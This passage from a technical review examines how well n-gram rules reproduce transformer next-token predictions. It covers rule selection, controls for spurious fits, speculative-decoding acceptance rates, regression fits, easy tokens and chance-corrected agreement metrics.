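The full ruleset beats the trivial one by roughly 0.03 on the stories and 0.06 on Wikipedia, with about a fiftieth as many rules. A few hundred n-gram patterns evidently give the selector useful candidates, and they can also reproduce distributions that are split among several tokens. But much of the agreement behind the average distance of 0.274 could still come from the selector, since a selector with trivial rules would do nearly as well.

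These distances also determine how often a large model would accept a rule's guesses in speculative decoding. In the version that preserves the large model's probabilities exactly, the chance that it accepts a guessed token is one minus the variational distance between the guesser's distribution and its own. *Not-a-Bandit* (2025) and *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) both give this formula. On TinyStories, the transformer would accept about 53 percent of back-off's guesses and 73 percent of the best-fitting rule's. On Wikipedia, the figures would be 40 and 61 percent. Even though the best-fitting rule is chosen using the transformer's own prediction, 27 percent of its probability on TinyStories and 39 percent on Wikipedia would have to move to other tokens to match the transformer's distribution.

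In one version of speculative decoding, the large model accepts a guess only if it matches the model's own top token, so the acceptance rate for a single guess equals top-1 agreement. But only back-off could make a transformer faster, because finding the best-fitting rule requires running the transformer.

### How much a choice of rule can convey

Someone who has the rules but not the transformer could reconstruct the best-fitting predictions from a list of which rule to use at each position, so the selection supplies no more information than this list contains. Picking one of N rules conveys at most log₂ N bits, which is 3 bits per token for the eight suffix rules and 7 for the 128 subgram rules. For the full ruleset, the limit is 9.3 bits with the corrected count of 610 rules, or 8.6 with the 378 in Nguyen's footnote. For the one-token rules, it is 15 bits.

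For comparison, the transformer's loss per token was 1.11 nats (1.6 bits) on held-out stories and 2.26 nats (3.3 bits) on Wikipedia. Loss measures how much information about the actual next token is still missing after the model's prediction. The choice of a rule can therefore carry almost six times as much information as it would take to identify the actual next token in a story, given the transformer's probabilities.

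An uncompressed list of the rule choices for the 22,000 test tokens would take about 25 kilobytes, while the stories themselves would take about 4.4 kilobytes if compressed using the transformer.

The true figure must be lower than the 9.3-bit upper bound. Many rules give identical or nearly identical distributions at a given position, so choosing between them conveys little or nothing, and the selector surely uses some templates far more than others. For top-1 agreement, the relevant number is how many different top tokens the rules offer. If 610 rules have only four top tokens between them, the choice conveys at most 2 bits about the top token. The calculation shows only that selection could supply a lot of information, which is a reason to measure how much it does supply.

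Trivial rules can enter the ruleset unnoticed when patterns have very few matches. A pattern with a single match in the training text works as a one-token rule. Suppose twenty of the 610 patterns at some position have a single match each, and eight different tokens follow them. The selector can then choose from eight one-token rules, and the model's top prediction has a fair chance of being one of those eight tokens.

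Nine of the 56 rules in the Roxy trace have just one or two matches, compared with four when Nguyen allowed only suffix rules. In the two Wikipedia extracts he shows, five of about a hundred rules have so few. One extract concerns a music video that premiered on the television channel CMT on February 15. For the token after "15", the best-fitting rule matches the sequence "MT", any token, "February", any token, "5", which occurs once in 4.4 billion tokens.

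Such a rule often does no harm. A comma follows that date, and plenty of more common patterns about dates would also have predicted a comma. In the suffix version of the Roxy story, the best-fitting rule after "One day" uses the phrase ", and hills. One day", which has only one match in the training text. The much more common ". One day" is followed by a comma at least 85 percent of the time, so it has the same top token. The selector picks the rare phrase because a probability of exactly 1 is slightly closer to the prediction of a very confident model. Rare matches matter only at uncertain positions, where no common pattern has the model's top token. We don't know how many of these there are, because Nguyen doesn't report agreement by number of matches.

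### Selected rules that improve while the counts stay fixed

The best evidence that the choice of rule reflects knowledge comes from training. Nguyen repeated the matching at successive stages of training the TinyStories transformer, using the same rules each time, with counts from the complete training text. At each stage he found the rule closest to the model's predictions and measured how well that rule predicted the actual story.

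The selected rules became more accurate as training went on, for every ruleset that allowed more than one token of context. The rules themselves had not changed, so the improvement must have come from the selection.

The toy example about the cat shows how this can happen. Suppose the real next word is "fire". Early in training the model favours "river", and the closest rule is "by the", which also ranks "river" highest. Later the model favours "fire", and the closest rule becomes "sat by the". The position counts as an agreement both times, but only the second rule predicts the real next word. The model learned something between these two points, which shows up as a change in the closest rule.

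With a limit of four tokens or fewer, the average distance between the model and its closest rule eventually started to rise, but the selected rules' accuracy held steady or kept improving. Nguyen compares the rules to a mesh in the space of possible distributions. The model moves through this space as it trains, and its distance from the mesh can stop shrinking while the nearest point on the mesh keeps changing.

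We would expect a rising curve even with trivial rules, because the selected rule's accuracy would then equal the model's own, so we can't use the curve to work out what share of the knowledge is in the selection. The selector can also find the right answer only if one of the n-gram rules gives it. Still, the same counts predict better under a better-trained selector, which makes it hard to argue that the counts alone account for the predictions.

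The final scores support the same conclusion. A transformer of 160 million parameters predicted held-out stories with 63.2 percent accuracy after one pass through TinyStories and 69.6 percent after four. Yet agreement with the best-fitting rule was 77.9 percent for the one-pass model and 78.0 percent for the four-pass model, too close to show which was better. On Wikipedia, a model of 1.4 billion parameters was 4.9 points more accurate than one of 160 million (54.9 percent against 50.0), and agreement differed by 1.2 points. The same set of rules thus fits weaker and stronger models about equally well. A flexible ruleset should be able to do this, but a single fixed rule generally can't.

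### Controls that would settle more

This problem is familiar in statistics. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses to human emotions, because they had run many tests without correcting for the number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has similar problems. When several explanations fit the data equally well, the chance of finding a spurious one grows with the number and complexity of the explanations considered. The paper proposes running the same analysis on an explicit alternative known to lack the property being tested for.

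One way to test how much agreement comes from choosing the rule afterwards is to repeat the selection with an equally large set of irrelevant rules. One could apply the 610 templates to seven tokens from a random place in a different story, then pick the rule whose prediction is closest to the transformer's, exactly as before. Some of these rules would still match, because even irrelevant rules often predict a full stop or "the". A stricter version would use only places where the last token is the same, so that the irrelevant rules' predictions at least fit the immediate grammar. The 78 percent agreement would be impressive if the irrelevant rules matched the transformer at 40 percent of positions, but not if they matched at 70 percent.

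The irrelevant rules need to be realistic. Picking 610 tokens at random would cover less than 2 percent of the vocabulary, and any sensible ruleset would easily beat that. Work on sparse dictionaries, which break a network's internal activity into components that people can try to interpret, shows how much a demanding control can change how a result is interpreted. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers kept parts of the dictionary at or near their random starting values and trained the rest. These dictionaries scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Without this control, the score of 0.90 would have looked like evidence that training had found the right components.

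A check that needs less compute is to count how many different top tokens the ruleset gives at each position. This requires only the n-gram counts, which Nguyen released, and no transformer. The result will be more than one at almost every position, because the no-context rule always predicts the most common token in the training text. It would be more informative to measure how often some rule also has the model's second choice as its top token. Where the ruleset could have matched the second choice as easily as the first, we learn little from a match with the first.

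The most direct test would be to train a selector on some stories to learn when each rule tends to fit the transformer's predictions. The selector would then choose a rule for each position in new stories using only the context, not the transformer's output. No published study appears to have done this with rules like Nguyen's, though several have done part of it.

Neubig and Dyer came closest, eight years before his paper. They trained small neural networks to set the weight of each n-gram length at each position. The inputs were how often each recent phrase occurred in the training text, how many different words had followed it, and, in some versions, the previous word. Neubig and Dyer scored the result on how well it predicted real text. Their measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a predictor is choosing between (lower is better).

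| Method | News text | Scientific text |
|---|---|---|
| Raw counts, weights from a standard formula | 220.5 | 265.9 |
| Raw counts, learned weights | 142.6 | 158.4 |
| Adjusted counts, standard formula | 140.8 | 156.5 |
| Adjusted counts, learned weights | 135.2 | 149.1 |
| Neural language model | 105.9 | 116.9 |

Learning the weights from context helped enormously with raw counts, the kind Nguyen uses. This suggests that the context contains much of the information needed to select a rule, and that back-off's 56.7 percent probably understates what n-gram rules can do without seeing the answer. When the counts were adjusted for rare phrases by a well-known method, learned weights closed only about a sixth of the gap to the neural model. A selector that uses only context and plain phrases would therefore probably fall well short of a transformer. However, the experiment used only about one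 million words of news and two million of scientific text, and the networks that learned the weights had no gapped patterns to choose from. They could also blend several rules, which Nguyen's procedure doesn't allow.

*Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-head Ngram Models* (Kim, Mantena and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler method of this kind. It adds to an n-gram model a hand-built component that searches for similar passages earlier in the current text. A threshold on the length of the match, set beforehand, determines which source to use. Kim and colleagues also tested their predictions against text, so their results don't show how often such a policy would pick a transformer's top token.

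*Hybrid Spark* (2026) shows that, at least for copied text, the context can be used to predict when an n-gram will match a model. It describes a speculative decoding system that copies phrases from earlier in the same text and uses logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, to estimate whether the large model will accept them. The designers fitted the formula to the large model's outputs, with the length of the match among its inputs. When a full match ran beyond 30 tokens, the model accepted more than 99 percent of the copied tokens. For shorter copies, it accepted the first token 86 percent of the time. Choosing among 610 patterns counted over a whole training set is harder, and most positions in a story don't continue a long copied passage.

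The missing selector will have to be small. Neubig and Dyer's rewriting of neural models implies that a selector with the capacity of a transformer could reach full agreement even with one-token rules, so a high score would not show that the n-gram rules had contributed anything. A fair test would compare the same small selector with the real rules and with the irrelevant ones. If it reached 75 percent agreement on new stories with the real rules and far less with the irrelevant ones, most of the headline agreement would remain when the rules are chosen in advance. If it reached only about 60 percent with the real rules, most of the 21 points above back-off would come from using the transformer to choose the rules.

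## How well n-gram predictions do when fixed in advance

Nguyen's back-off, which leaves no rule to choose, agreed with the model's predictions 57 percent of the time on the stories and 44 percent on Wikipedia. Several other groups have tested n-gram predictors of this kind, often with much larger models than his. They measured related but different things: how closely a model's probabilities follow the counts, how often the counts predict human writing, and how often a large model accepts an n-gram's guess.

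### One formula for every word

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen made the broadest comparison, in *Language Model Behavioral Phases*. They analysed 1,418 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. Most were transformers, but some used two other designs, Mamba and RWKV.

The test set was about 117,000 sentences from web pages, none of which occurred in the models' training text. The model read each sentence up to the one word it had to predict, which was always the fifth or later, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to the correct word.

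For each checkpoint, they then found the weights that best reproduced the model's log-probabilities with a formula of this form:

log P(word) ≈ a + b₁ × log(frequency) + b₂ × log(5-gram probability) + b₃ × similarity

Frequency is how common the word is overall. The 5-gram probability comes from counts of which words followed the last four words, with a form of back-off that multiplies the result by 0.4 for each context word it drops. Similarity is how close the word is in meaning to the words before it, so "dog" scores higher than "car" after a phrase about a vet.

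The weights are the same for every word. They come from the model's outputs, but there are only four per checkpoint, so they can hold almost no information about individual words. Nguyen's method can hold more because it chooses a rule separately at each position. The researchers set the weights on 77,999 words, and the formula fitted almost equally well on 39,474 others.

They measured the fit by R², the share of the variance in the model's log-probabilities that the formula accounts for. An R² of 1 means the formula reproduces every value, and an R² of 0 means it does no better than predicting the average log-probability for every word. The fit changed a great deal during training, in three phases that were similar in every model.

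| Phase | Weight on frequency | Weight on 5-gram probability | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises sharply from about zero | Dips slightly below zero | Peaks at 0.86 to 0.98, depending on the model |
| 2 | Falls | Rises sharply | Falls sharply |
| 3 | Settles | Settles | Levels off in smaller models, stays at or above 0.5 in all |

In the first phase, the model learns which words are common. It gives "the" a high probability and "rhinoceros" a low one, largely regardless of context. In the second phase, its probabilities start to follow short phrases. A separate analysis of the correlations shows the same progression in finer steps. The models came closest to single-word frequencies first, then to counts of pairs, triples, and so on up to sequences of five words.

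According to the paper's abstract, three simple heuristics explain "up to 98%" of the variance in language model behaviour. That figure is the highest peak for any model, reached when word frequency dominates the predictions. A checkpoint from this stage would be useless for writing or answering questions. For finished models, the results support the claim that the formula explains at least half of the variance. The formula's typical error, as a share of the spread in the model's log-probabilities, is the square root of 1 − R², which is 14 percent at an R² of 0.98 and 71 percent at 0.5.

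R² fell most in the largest models of the Pythia family, a set of transformers that all trained on the same text. The drop came in the last phase of training, when these models were already ahead of the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen take this as a sign that the large models' predictions had begun to reflect more complex cues. The timing alone can't establish that, since many things change as a large model trains. But the n-gram formula did describe the models less well as they became more capable.

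Half the variance is still a lot for a formula with four numbers to explain, and the formula did so for every model tested, at every stage of training after the first few steps. The models also kept giving common words more probability than the 5-gram counts alone would predict. So the formula captures something that persists in finished models, including those with billions of parameters.

Some of the models were trained on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and others on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Counts from either collection fitted both groups about equally well, so the formula seems to capture general regularities of English more than the particular phrases a model saw in training.

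The n-gram predictions might fit less well in long documents. Each model in the test was given only the beginning of a single sentence, and a transformer's advantage over a 5-gram should be greater when it can also use earlier paragraphs.

### Variance explained and top-1 agreement

The regression uses only the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next at each position. It doesn't take into account which word the model ranked first, so an R² of 0.5 can't be compared with Nguyen's 78 percent or read as "n-grams account for half of the model's predictions".

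R² can be high even when top-1 agreement is zero. Suppose the formula's probability for the actual next word is always either a third higher or a quarter lower than the model's. Errors of that size can turn the model's 40 percent for "play" and 30 percent for "climb" into 30 and 40, so the model and the formula could have different top words at every position. Each error is 0.29 in natural logarithms. If the log-probabilities of the test words have a standard deviation of 3, which is plausible when some words are near certain and others very surprising, then R² = 1 − 0.29²/3² ≈ 0.99.

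Top-1 agreement can also be high when R² is low. Two predictors might both rank "play" first at every position, while one gives the less likely "climb" 5 percent and the other gives it 0.05 percent. Top-1 agreement is then 100 percent, but R² will be low if the next word is often one, like "climb", to which they give very different probabilities.

R² also depends on how much the test words vary. Much of the variance in an early checkpoint's predictions comes from the difference between common and rare words. A list of word frequencies easily reproduces this difference, even though its top word is the same in every context.

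### Larger models are less like 5-grams

Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, found a similar effect of model size with a different test. They used 3,085 unfinished sentences, nearly all of seven to ten words, for which psychologists had collected at least 100 people's guesses at the next word. They compared how Pythia models and a 5-gram counter built from Wikipedia ranked the possible continuations. The rank correlation with the 5-gram counter fell from 0.57 for the model with 70 million parameters to 0.44 for the one with 2.8 billion.

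Over the same range, the models' rankings generally moved closer to people's. Jacobs and Grobol give the example "He hated bees and feared encountering a". The top five continuations of a 160-million-parameter model include "new", which often follows "a" but has nothing to do with bees. The top five of the 2.8-billion-parameter model include "colony" instead. Both models have the same top two, "swarm" and "bee", so a comparison of top tokens would have missed the change. This may partly explain why Nguyen's agreement figures barely changed with model size.

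Some of the models' similarity to n-grams seems to come from repeated passages in the training text. Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile correlated less with the 5-gram scores, and the drop was largest in the small models.

A correlation of 0.44 is still substantial. The evidence is limited because the sentences are short and written for experiments, and because the n-gram counts come from Wikipedia, which is only part of what Pythia trained on. Counts from the full training text might give higher correlations at every model size. But this result and the regression, which used different material, both suggest that n-gram statistics describe large models less well than small ones.

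### Longest match as a reference point

Using counts alone, the longest-match predictor in *Infini-gram* correctly predicted 47 percent of tokens in human writing. A prediction counted as correct when the actual next token received more than half of the probability. Liu and colleagues built indexes covering 5 trillion tokens in total, but this result comes from the 360-billion-token index. A 5-gram model built from the same text reached 29 percent. When the match was at least 15 tokens long, the longest-match predictor's accuracy was above 75 percent. Liu and colleagues also scored text written by neural models of up to 70 billion parameters and found accuracy similar to that for human text. Some of this text came from greedy decoding, in which a model always outputs its top token, so the score there is a kind of top-1 agreement with a rule fixed in advance. A level around 47 percent would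 be close to what Nguyen's back-off reached on Wikipedia, and far below what his best-fitting rules reached.

### Guesses that a large model accepts or rejects

Speculative decoding provides a practical test of the same kind. A predictor that uses little compute, called the drafter, makes its guess before the large model has run, so nobody can pick a guess because it matches the large model's output.

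The acceptance rate equals top-1 agreement only with greedy decoding and one guess per position. When the model samples its output, the two can differ sharply, as *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (2026) shows. If one predictor gives two tokens probabilities of 51 and 49 percent and the other reverses them, top-1 agreement is zero, but the model accepts 98 percent of the guesses.

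Published acceptance rates also differ in what they count. After a rejection, the model discards the rest of the draft, including tokens that might have been right. Suppose a drafter proposes five tokens at a time, and each has a 60 percent chance of acceptance if the ones before it were accepted. On average the model keeps 1.4 of the five, so the drafter's acceptance rate could be reported as 60 percent of the tokens checked before the draft is discarded or 28 percent of all tokens proposed.

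The acceptance rate also depends on how many alternatives are proposed. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, tested a learned drafter on a model with 8 billion parameters. When the drafter proposed a single chain of three tokens, the model accepted 41.5 percent of them. When the drafter proposed 21 tokens arranged as a tree of alternatives, the model accepted only 9.5 percent, but each step produced 2.92 tokens instead of 2.25. More candidates gave more matches, as they do in Nguyen's rulesets, but here the acceptance rate also counts the rejected candidates.

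The drafters most like Nguyen's rules take their counts from a fixed body of text. Paudel, Ginn and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality*, built such drafters for 13 languages and tested them on models with 3 and 9 billion parameters. The models accepted far fewer guesses from the n-gram drafters than from small neural models. In every language, using only the last token worked better than using more context, probably because longer phrases seldom recur in collections of only 46,000 to 25 million tokens. Acceptance would presumably be higher with counts from hundreds of billions of tokens.

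Even so, the n-gram drafters often saved as much time as the neural ones, because they cost almost nothing to run. The usual formula for the gain shows how misleading speed can be as a measure of agreement:

speed-up = (1 + α + α² + … + αᵏ) ÷ (1 + kc)

Here α is the chance that the large model accepts a guess, k is the number of guesses, and c is the time the drafter takes per guess as a fraction of the large model's time. Suppose a neural drafter has α = 0.8 and c = 0.375, the value of c that Liu, Yu and colleagues estimate for one pair of models. With three guesses, the speed-up is 1.39. A drafter that takes no time achieves the same speed-up with an α of about 0.29.

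### Copying from the text at hand

Most n-gram drafters in current use instead search the prompt and the output so far for an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens, and copy what came next. Nguyen's rules can't do this because they are based only on counts from the training text. High acceptance for a copying drafter shows that the output repeats itself or its prompt, but is little evidence about training statistics.

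The effect of repetition is clearest in code editing. In one example from Liu, Yu and colleagues, the prompt contains a short program that defines a car and a request to change the car's colour from free text to a fixed list of options. The answer adds the list and reproduces most of the original program unchanged, so a copying drafter can correctly propose long stretches of it. On most other tasks, including chat, summaries and school mathematics, the copying drafter was generally less effective than learned drafters. The model usually accepted only short runs of its proposed tokens, though occasionally it accepted more than 15 in a row.

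The benefit shrinks steadily as the output departs from the prompt. *Hybrid Spark* compared a copying drafter with a learned one, and the table shows how much faster a 4-billion-parameter model edited code in its tests.

| Share of the program that changed | Copying drafter | Learned drafter |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | 7.4 times | 5.0 times |
| 10–15% | 4.1 times | 4.8 times |
| 30–35% | 2.3 times | 4.4 times |
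| 65–70% | 1.8 times | 4.5 times |

Models can also create the repetition themselves. When an 8-billion-parameter model worked through difficult science questions, Liu, Yu and colleagues found that copying produced between 1.6 and 3.7 tokens per step in answers of under 4,000 tokens, and between 2.7 and 5 in answers of more than 13,000. Long reasoning repeats the same variables, equations and phrases. The gain dropped near the end of an answer, probably because the model had switched from working through the problem to writing its conclusion.

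In *Hybrid Spark*, the model accepted the first copied token 76 percent of the time on general text and 88 percent on code edits. These rates cover only the steps at which the last five or more tokens had already occurred in the text, which was true of fewer than one step in ten in the general-text sample that the designers used to calibrate their system. The 76 percent therefore measures agreement only where copying was possible, so it does not confirm Nguyen's 78 percent, which covers every position.

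In the same experiments, the drafter copies from the longest match, but the text often contains a second match. When the second match led to a different next token, the model accepted the drafter's first token only 24 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent otherwise. Someone who saw the model's answer first could switch to the second match whenever it was right, and so would score higher at these positions.

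## How far agreement reflects tokens that any good predictor gets right

A rule fixed in advance can still match a transformer simply because the next token was obvious. After "Once upon a", nearly any predictor of English will choose "time". Such matches tell us little about whether the transformer works like an n-gram model, because other kinds of predictor would match it there too. Nguyen does not break his agreement figures down by entropy, so we can't tell from them how much of the 78 percent comes from easy tokens, where one continuation dominates, though his other figures put some limits on the amount.

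### Obvious continuations in a printed story

The Roxy story begins "Once upon a time, in a big forest, there lived a rhinoceros named Roxy." The match counts Nguyen printed for each best-fitting suffix rule show how predictable this opening is. In the training text, "Once" starts 67 percent of the stories, "upon" follows an opening "Once" 88 percent of the time, and "a" follows "Once upon" 99.9 percent of the time. A comma follows "upon a time" in at least 77 percent of cases. The transformer and the best-fitting rules both correctly predicted all five tokens, counting the comma, of "Once upon a time,".

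Word endings are also easy to predict. After "there lived a", both predictors predicted "little", but the next token was "rh", the start of "rhinoceros". Both then correctly predicted "in", "oc" and "eros", so one surprising word added three easy tokens to the score. A tokenizer that cut words into smaller pieces would generally create more of these easy tokens, and agreement could rise without any change in how the transformer works.

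Some word endings are hard to predict. After "named R", both predictors chose "emy", for Remy, but the next token was "oxy". A position can also be easy even when the obvious token turns out to be wrong. After "Once upon a time," both chose "there", but this story continues with "in", which follows those words at most 3 percent of the time in the training text.

Easy tokens produce agreement even between predictors whose probabilities differ widely. If the transformer gives its top token 97 percent and the next one 2 percent, the gap is 0.95, and any predictor within a variational distance of 0.475 must have the same top token. Back-off's average distance on the stories was 0.466, so a predictor that far off would still match here. With a gap of 0.02, only a distance below 0.01 guarantees a match.

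*When Is a Draft Accepted?* derives a similar result for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is finite when both predictors are neural networks. For a gap γ, the divergence needed to change the top token is at least

½(1 + γ) ln(1 + γ) + ½(1 − γ) ln(1 − γ)

For small gaps this is about γ²/2. It is 0.005 for a gap of 0.1 and 0.49 for a gap of 0.9, so a predictor can be about a hundred times further off at the position with the larger gap and still be certain to match.

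### Different models find the same tokens easy

Easy tokens make up much of the text that models write. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured entropy in a model's step-by-step reasoning and found that about half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, which means the model was nearly certain of them. Only 20 percent had an entropy above 0.672. The lowest values were mostly at tokens that finished a word or completed part of a sentence. Human-written text probably has a smaller share of easy tokens, since a model's output tends to follow its own predictions.

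*Shorthand for Thought* (2026) compared the entropies that two models assigned to the same 22.9 million tokens of reasoning. The correlation ranged from 0.77 to 0.84, depending on the type of token. The two models belong to the same family, so unrelated models might correlate less.

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *NUDGING*, break down agreement between two models by how certain one of them is, which is missing for n-gram rules. They compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 with a version trained further to follow instructions. The second model answered school mathematics problems, and they checked at each token whether the original had the same top prediction. The two mostly agreed where the original was very certain, and disagreed more than 90 percent of the time where its top token had a probability below 0.1. But only 11 percent of positions had a top probability below 0.5, so an overall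 agreement figure would mostly reflect positions where the original was fairly sure.

Small and large models show a similar pattern. In *R2R* (2025), the small model's average entropy was 3.8 times as high at tokens where it diverged from the large model as at other tokens. The two models were also more likely to diverge on rare tokens.

In *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, Abdellatif (2026) found only a weak correlation (−0.15 to −0.20) between entropy and acceptance for 99,768 tokens that a 1.1-billion-parameter model proposed to a 7-billion-parameter one. Among the domains tested, chat had both the highest entropy and the highest acceptance rate. By contrast, *PARD-2* (2026) reports a strong correlation between a large model's confidence and its acceptance of proposed tokens.

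Part of the difference may come from the design. Abdellatif's small model proposed a tree of alternatives, which lowers the acceptance rate even at easy positions. Entropy is also an imperfect measure of easiness. The gap in probability between the top two tokens is a better guide to whether two predictors will agree. If a model gives one token 40 percent and spreads the rest evenly over a thousand others, the entropy is about 7 bits, even though the top token is far more likely than any other. Two tokens at 50 percent each have an entropy of only 1 bit, but neither is more likely than the other.

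### Where training runs agree, a rule usually fits

Another way to find predictable positions is to train the same model several times. Nguyen trained five transformers that differed only in the order of their training text. He took about 6,000 seven-token sequences from TinyStories, both rare and common, and recorded each model's next-token distribution. He measured variation between training runs by the average variational distance between pairs of models.

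He also looked for a single suffix rule that fitted all five models, choosing the one with the smallest average distance to them. This is a stricter test than the one behind the 78 percent, because the rule can't be chosen to fit the peculiarities of any one model.

Where the five runs gave similar predictions, some suffix rule usually fitted them well. This held for both common and rare sequences. It is unsurprising for common ones, since training pushes a model towards continuations that appear often in the training data. For rare ones, the counts for the full seven tokens were often a poor guide, but the counts for a shorter suffix came close to what all five models predicted. A repeat with about 6,800 six-token sequences from Wikipedia gave nearly identical results.

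A rule can be close to all five models only if the models are close to each other. By the triangle inequality, if a rule's average distance to the models is d, the average distance between the models can't exceed 2d. So when the models are on average 0.6 apart, no single rule can have an average distance to them below 0.3. The finding is informative because low variation between the models also came with a good fit, which the inequality doesn't guarantee.

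Nguyen suggests treating the high-variation predictions as noise and looking for underlying statistics in the stable ones. This is sensible, but it limits what a good fit shows, because the rules fit best where retraining changes the predictions little, and many other methods trained on the same text might make the same predictions there.

Variation between models can be low on hard tokens as well as easy ones. Five models can all give the same ten continuations about 10 percent each, so that variation is low but entropy is high. The experiment also gave the transformers only seven tokens of context. In a full story, five models might all predict a name introduced fifty tokens earlier, but no seven-token suffix rule could use that information.

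Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar divide in ordinary text. They compared five training runs of Pythia at each of several sizes, up to 410 million parameters, on 4,662 tokens. The runs agreed most on frequent tokens, on function words such as "the" and "of", and on tokens that the finished model gave a high probability. They agreed less on nouns, adjectives and verbs. On rare tokens, the models' predictions differed more after training than before it.

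Six of the ten listed low-divergence examples are word endings, such as "ptions", "ied" and "ters". The high-divergence examples also include word pieces, such as "LEY" and "agn", which probably come from names. This matches the Roxy trace, where the end of "rhinoceros" was easy to predict but the end of "Roxy" was not.

### Correcting for chance

Psychologists and computer scientists have long known that two accurate predictors must agree often, even if they have nothing else in common. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, addressed this when they compared people with image-recognition networks. They first measured c_obs, the share of images on which both were right or both were wrong, and then calculated the share expected if their errors were independent:

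c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two accuracies. Error consistency is the excess agreement as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) ÷ (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 0 means that two predictors' errors overlap as often as expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means that both are right and wrong on exactly the same items. Two independent predictors that are each 90 percent accurate will both be right on 81 percent of items and both be wrong on 1 percent, which makes c_exp 0.82. An observed overlap of 82 percent would give a κ of 0. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks were highly consistent with one another, but that their consistency with people was little better than chance.

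Error consistency treats two wrong answers as a match even when they differ. That is a serious drawback for next-token prediction, where there are tens of thousands of ways to be wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a replacement called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It multiplies the probabilities that two models give to each option, adds up the products, and averages the result over all questions:

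c_obs = average of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) ÷ (m − 1)

Here p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and m is the number of options, which this simplified version assumes is the same for every question. CAPA combines c_obs and c_exp in the same way as κ. With a vocabulary of 32,678 tokens, the second term of c_exp is nearly zero, because two models that err at random will almost never choose the same wrong token.

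For top-1 agreement, each predictor's chosen token gets a probability of 1. Otherwise, CAPA can be low even for identical distributions. If two models both assign 10 percent to each of the same ten tokens, c_obs is only 0.1 at that position.

*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) shows with a small example how much the choice of correction matters. Two predictors answer six questions. Both get the same five right and give different wrong answers to the sixth, so raw agreement is 83 percent. Cohen's kappa, an older correction based only on how often each answer occurs, gives 0.71. CAPA gives 0.45 in the paper's calculation, which leaves out the small second term, and 0.43 with that term included.

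Calculating CAPA for the main result requires the accuracy of the best-fitting rules, which Nguyen shows only as a curve. That accuracy could be anywhere from 47.6 to 91.6 percent, and CAPA falls from 0.67 to 0.39 across that range. So the agreement is well above what two independent predictors would produce.

### Why the correction is too small

Some tokens are easy for any good predictor, so independence is the wrong baseline for agreement on text. Suppose two predictors have accuracies of 70 and 55 percent. Both would be right at 38.5 percent of positions (0.70 × 0.55) if their correct answers were independent, but at 55 percent if the stronger one were right wherever the weaker one is.

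Now suppose half of the positions are easy and both predictors always get them right. At the other half, one is right 40 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, independently. Their overall accuracies are still 0.70 and 0.55, but they are both right at 52 percent of positions. Even if they never make the same error, CAPA is 0.22. Error consistency is 0.56, because it also counts positions where both are wrong in different ways as agreement. Both values are above zero only because the same half of the text is easy for both predictors.

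The example from Mishra and colleagues has the same weakness. The two predictors made different mistakes on the only question either got wrong, yet CAPA is clearly positive. The positive score may mean that the predictors are similar, or that the first five questions were easy.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a more suitable baseline. They compared 38 models on ten benchmarks and, for each pair, excluded questions that both models answered correctly, which removes most of the easy questions. To account for wrong answers that many models choose, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. The baseline still assumes that the chance of one model erring doesn't depend on whether the other errs, so it doesn't fully correct for questions that are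 hard for both.

Applying the same restriction to the n-gram rules leaves only positions where the transformer or the best-fitting rule was wrong. At these positions, the two had the same top token between 28 and 58 percent of the time, again depending on the rules' accuracy. Agreement of 78 percent looks considerably less impressive without the shared successes, but even 28 percent is far too high to be coincidence.

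### Shared errors

The strongest evidence that the rules capture more than correct answers comes from a simple subtraction. The transformer was right at 69.6 percent of positions, so the rule and the transformer can't both have been right at more than 69.6 percent. Since they agreed at 78.0 percent, at least 8.4 points of the agreement must be at tokens the transformer got wrong. It was wrong at 30.4 percent of positions, so the rules matched at least 28 percent of its errors. In general:

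matched share of errors ≥ (agreement − accuracy) ÷ (1 − accuracy)

| Text | Rules | Agreement | Model accuracy | Errors matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | Full ruleset, variational distance | 78.0% | 69.6% | at least 28% |
| TinyStories | Full ruleset, L∞ distance | 78.9% | 69.6% | at least 31% |
| Wikipedia | Full ruleset, variational distance | 65.0% | 54.9% | at least 22% |
| Wikipedia | Full ruleset, L∞ distance | 67.7% | 54.9% | at least 28% |
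| TinyStories | Subgram ruleset, variational distance | 71.1% | 69.6% | at least 5% |
| TinyStories | Back-off | 56.7% | 69.6% | no lower bound |
| Wikipedia | Back-off | 43.9% | 54.9% | no lower bound |

Shared errors count in favour of the rules. Two predictors can reach the same correct token by very different methods because the text gives them a common target, but that target can't explain why they make the same error. When the transformer and the rule both predict "play" where the Roxy story has "climb", their agreement must have another source. However, choosing the rule after seeing the transformer's prediction also inflates agreement on errors.

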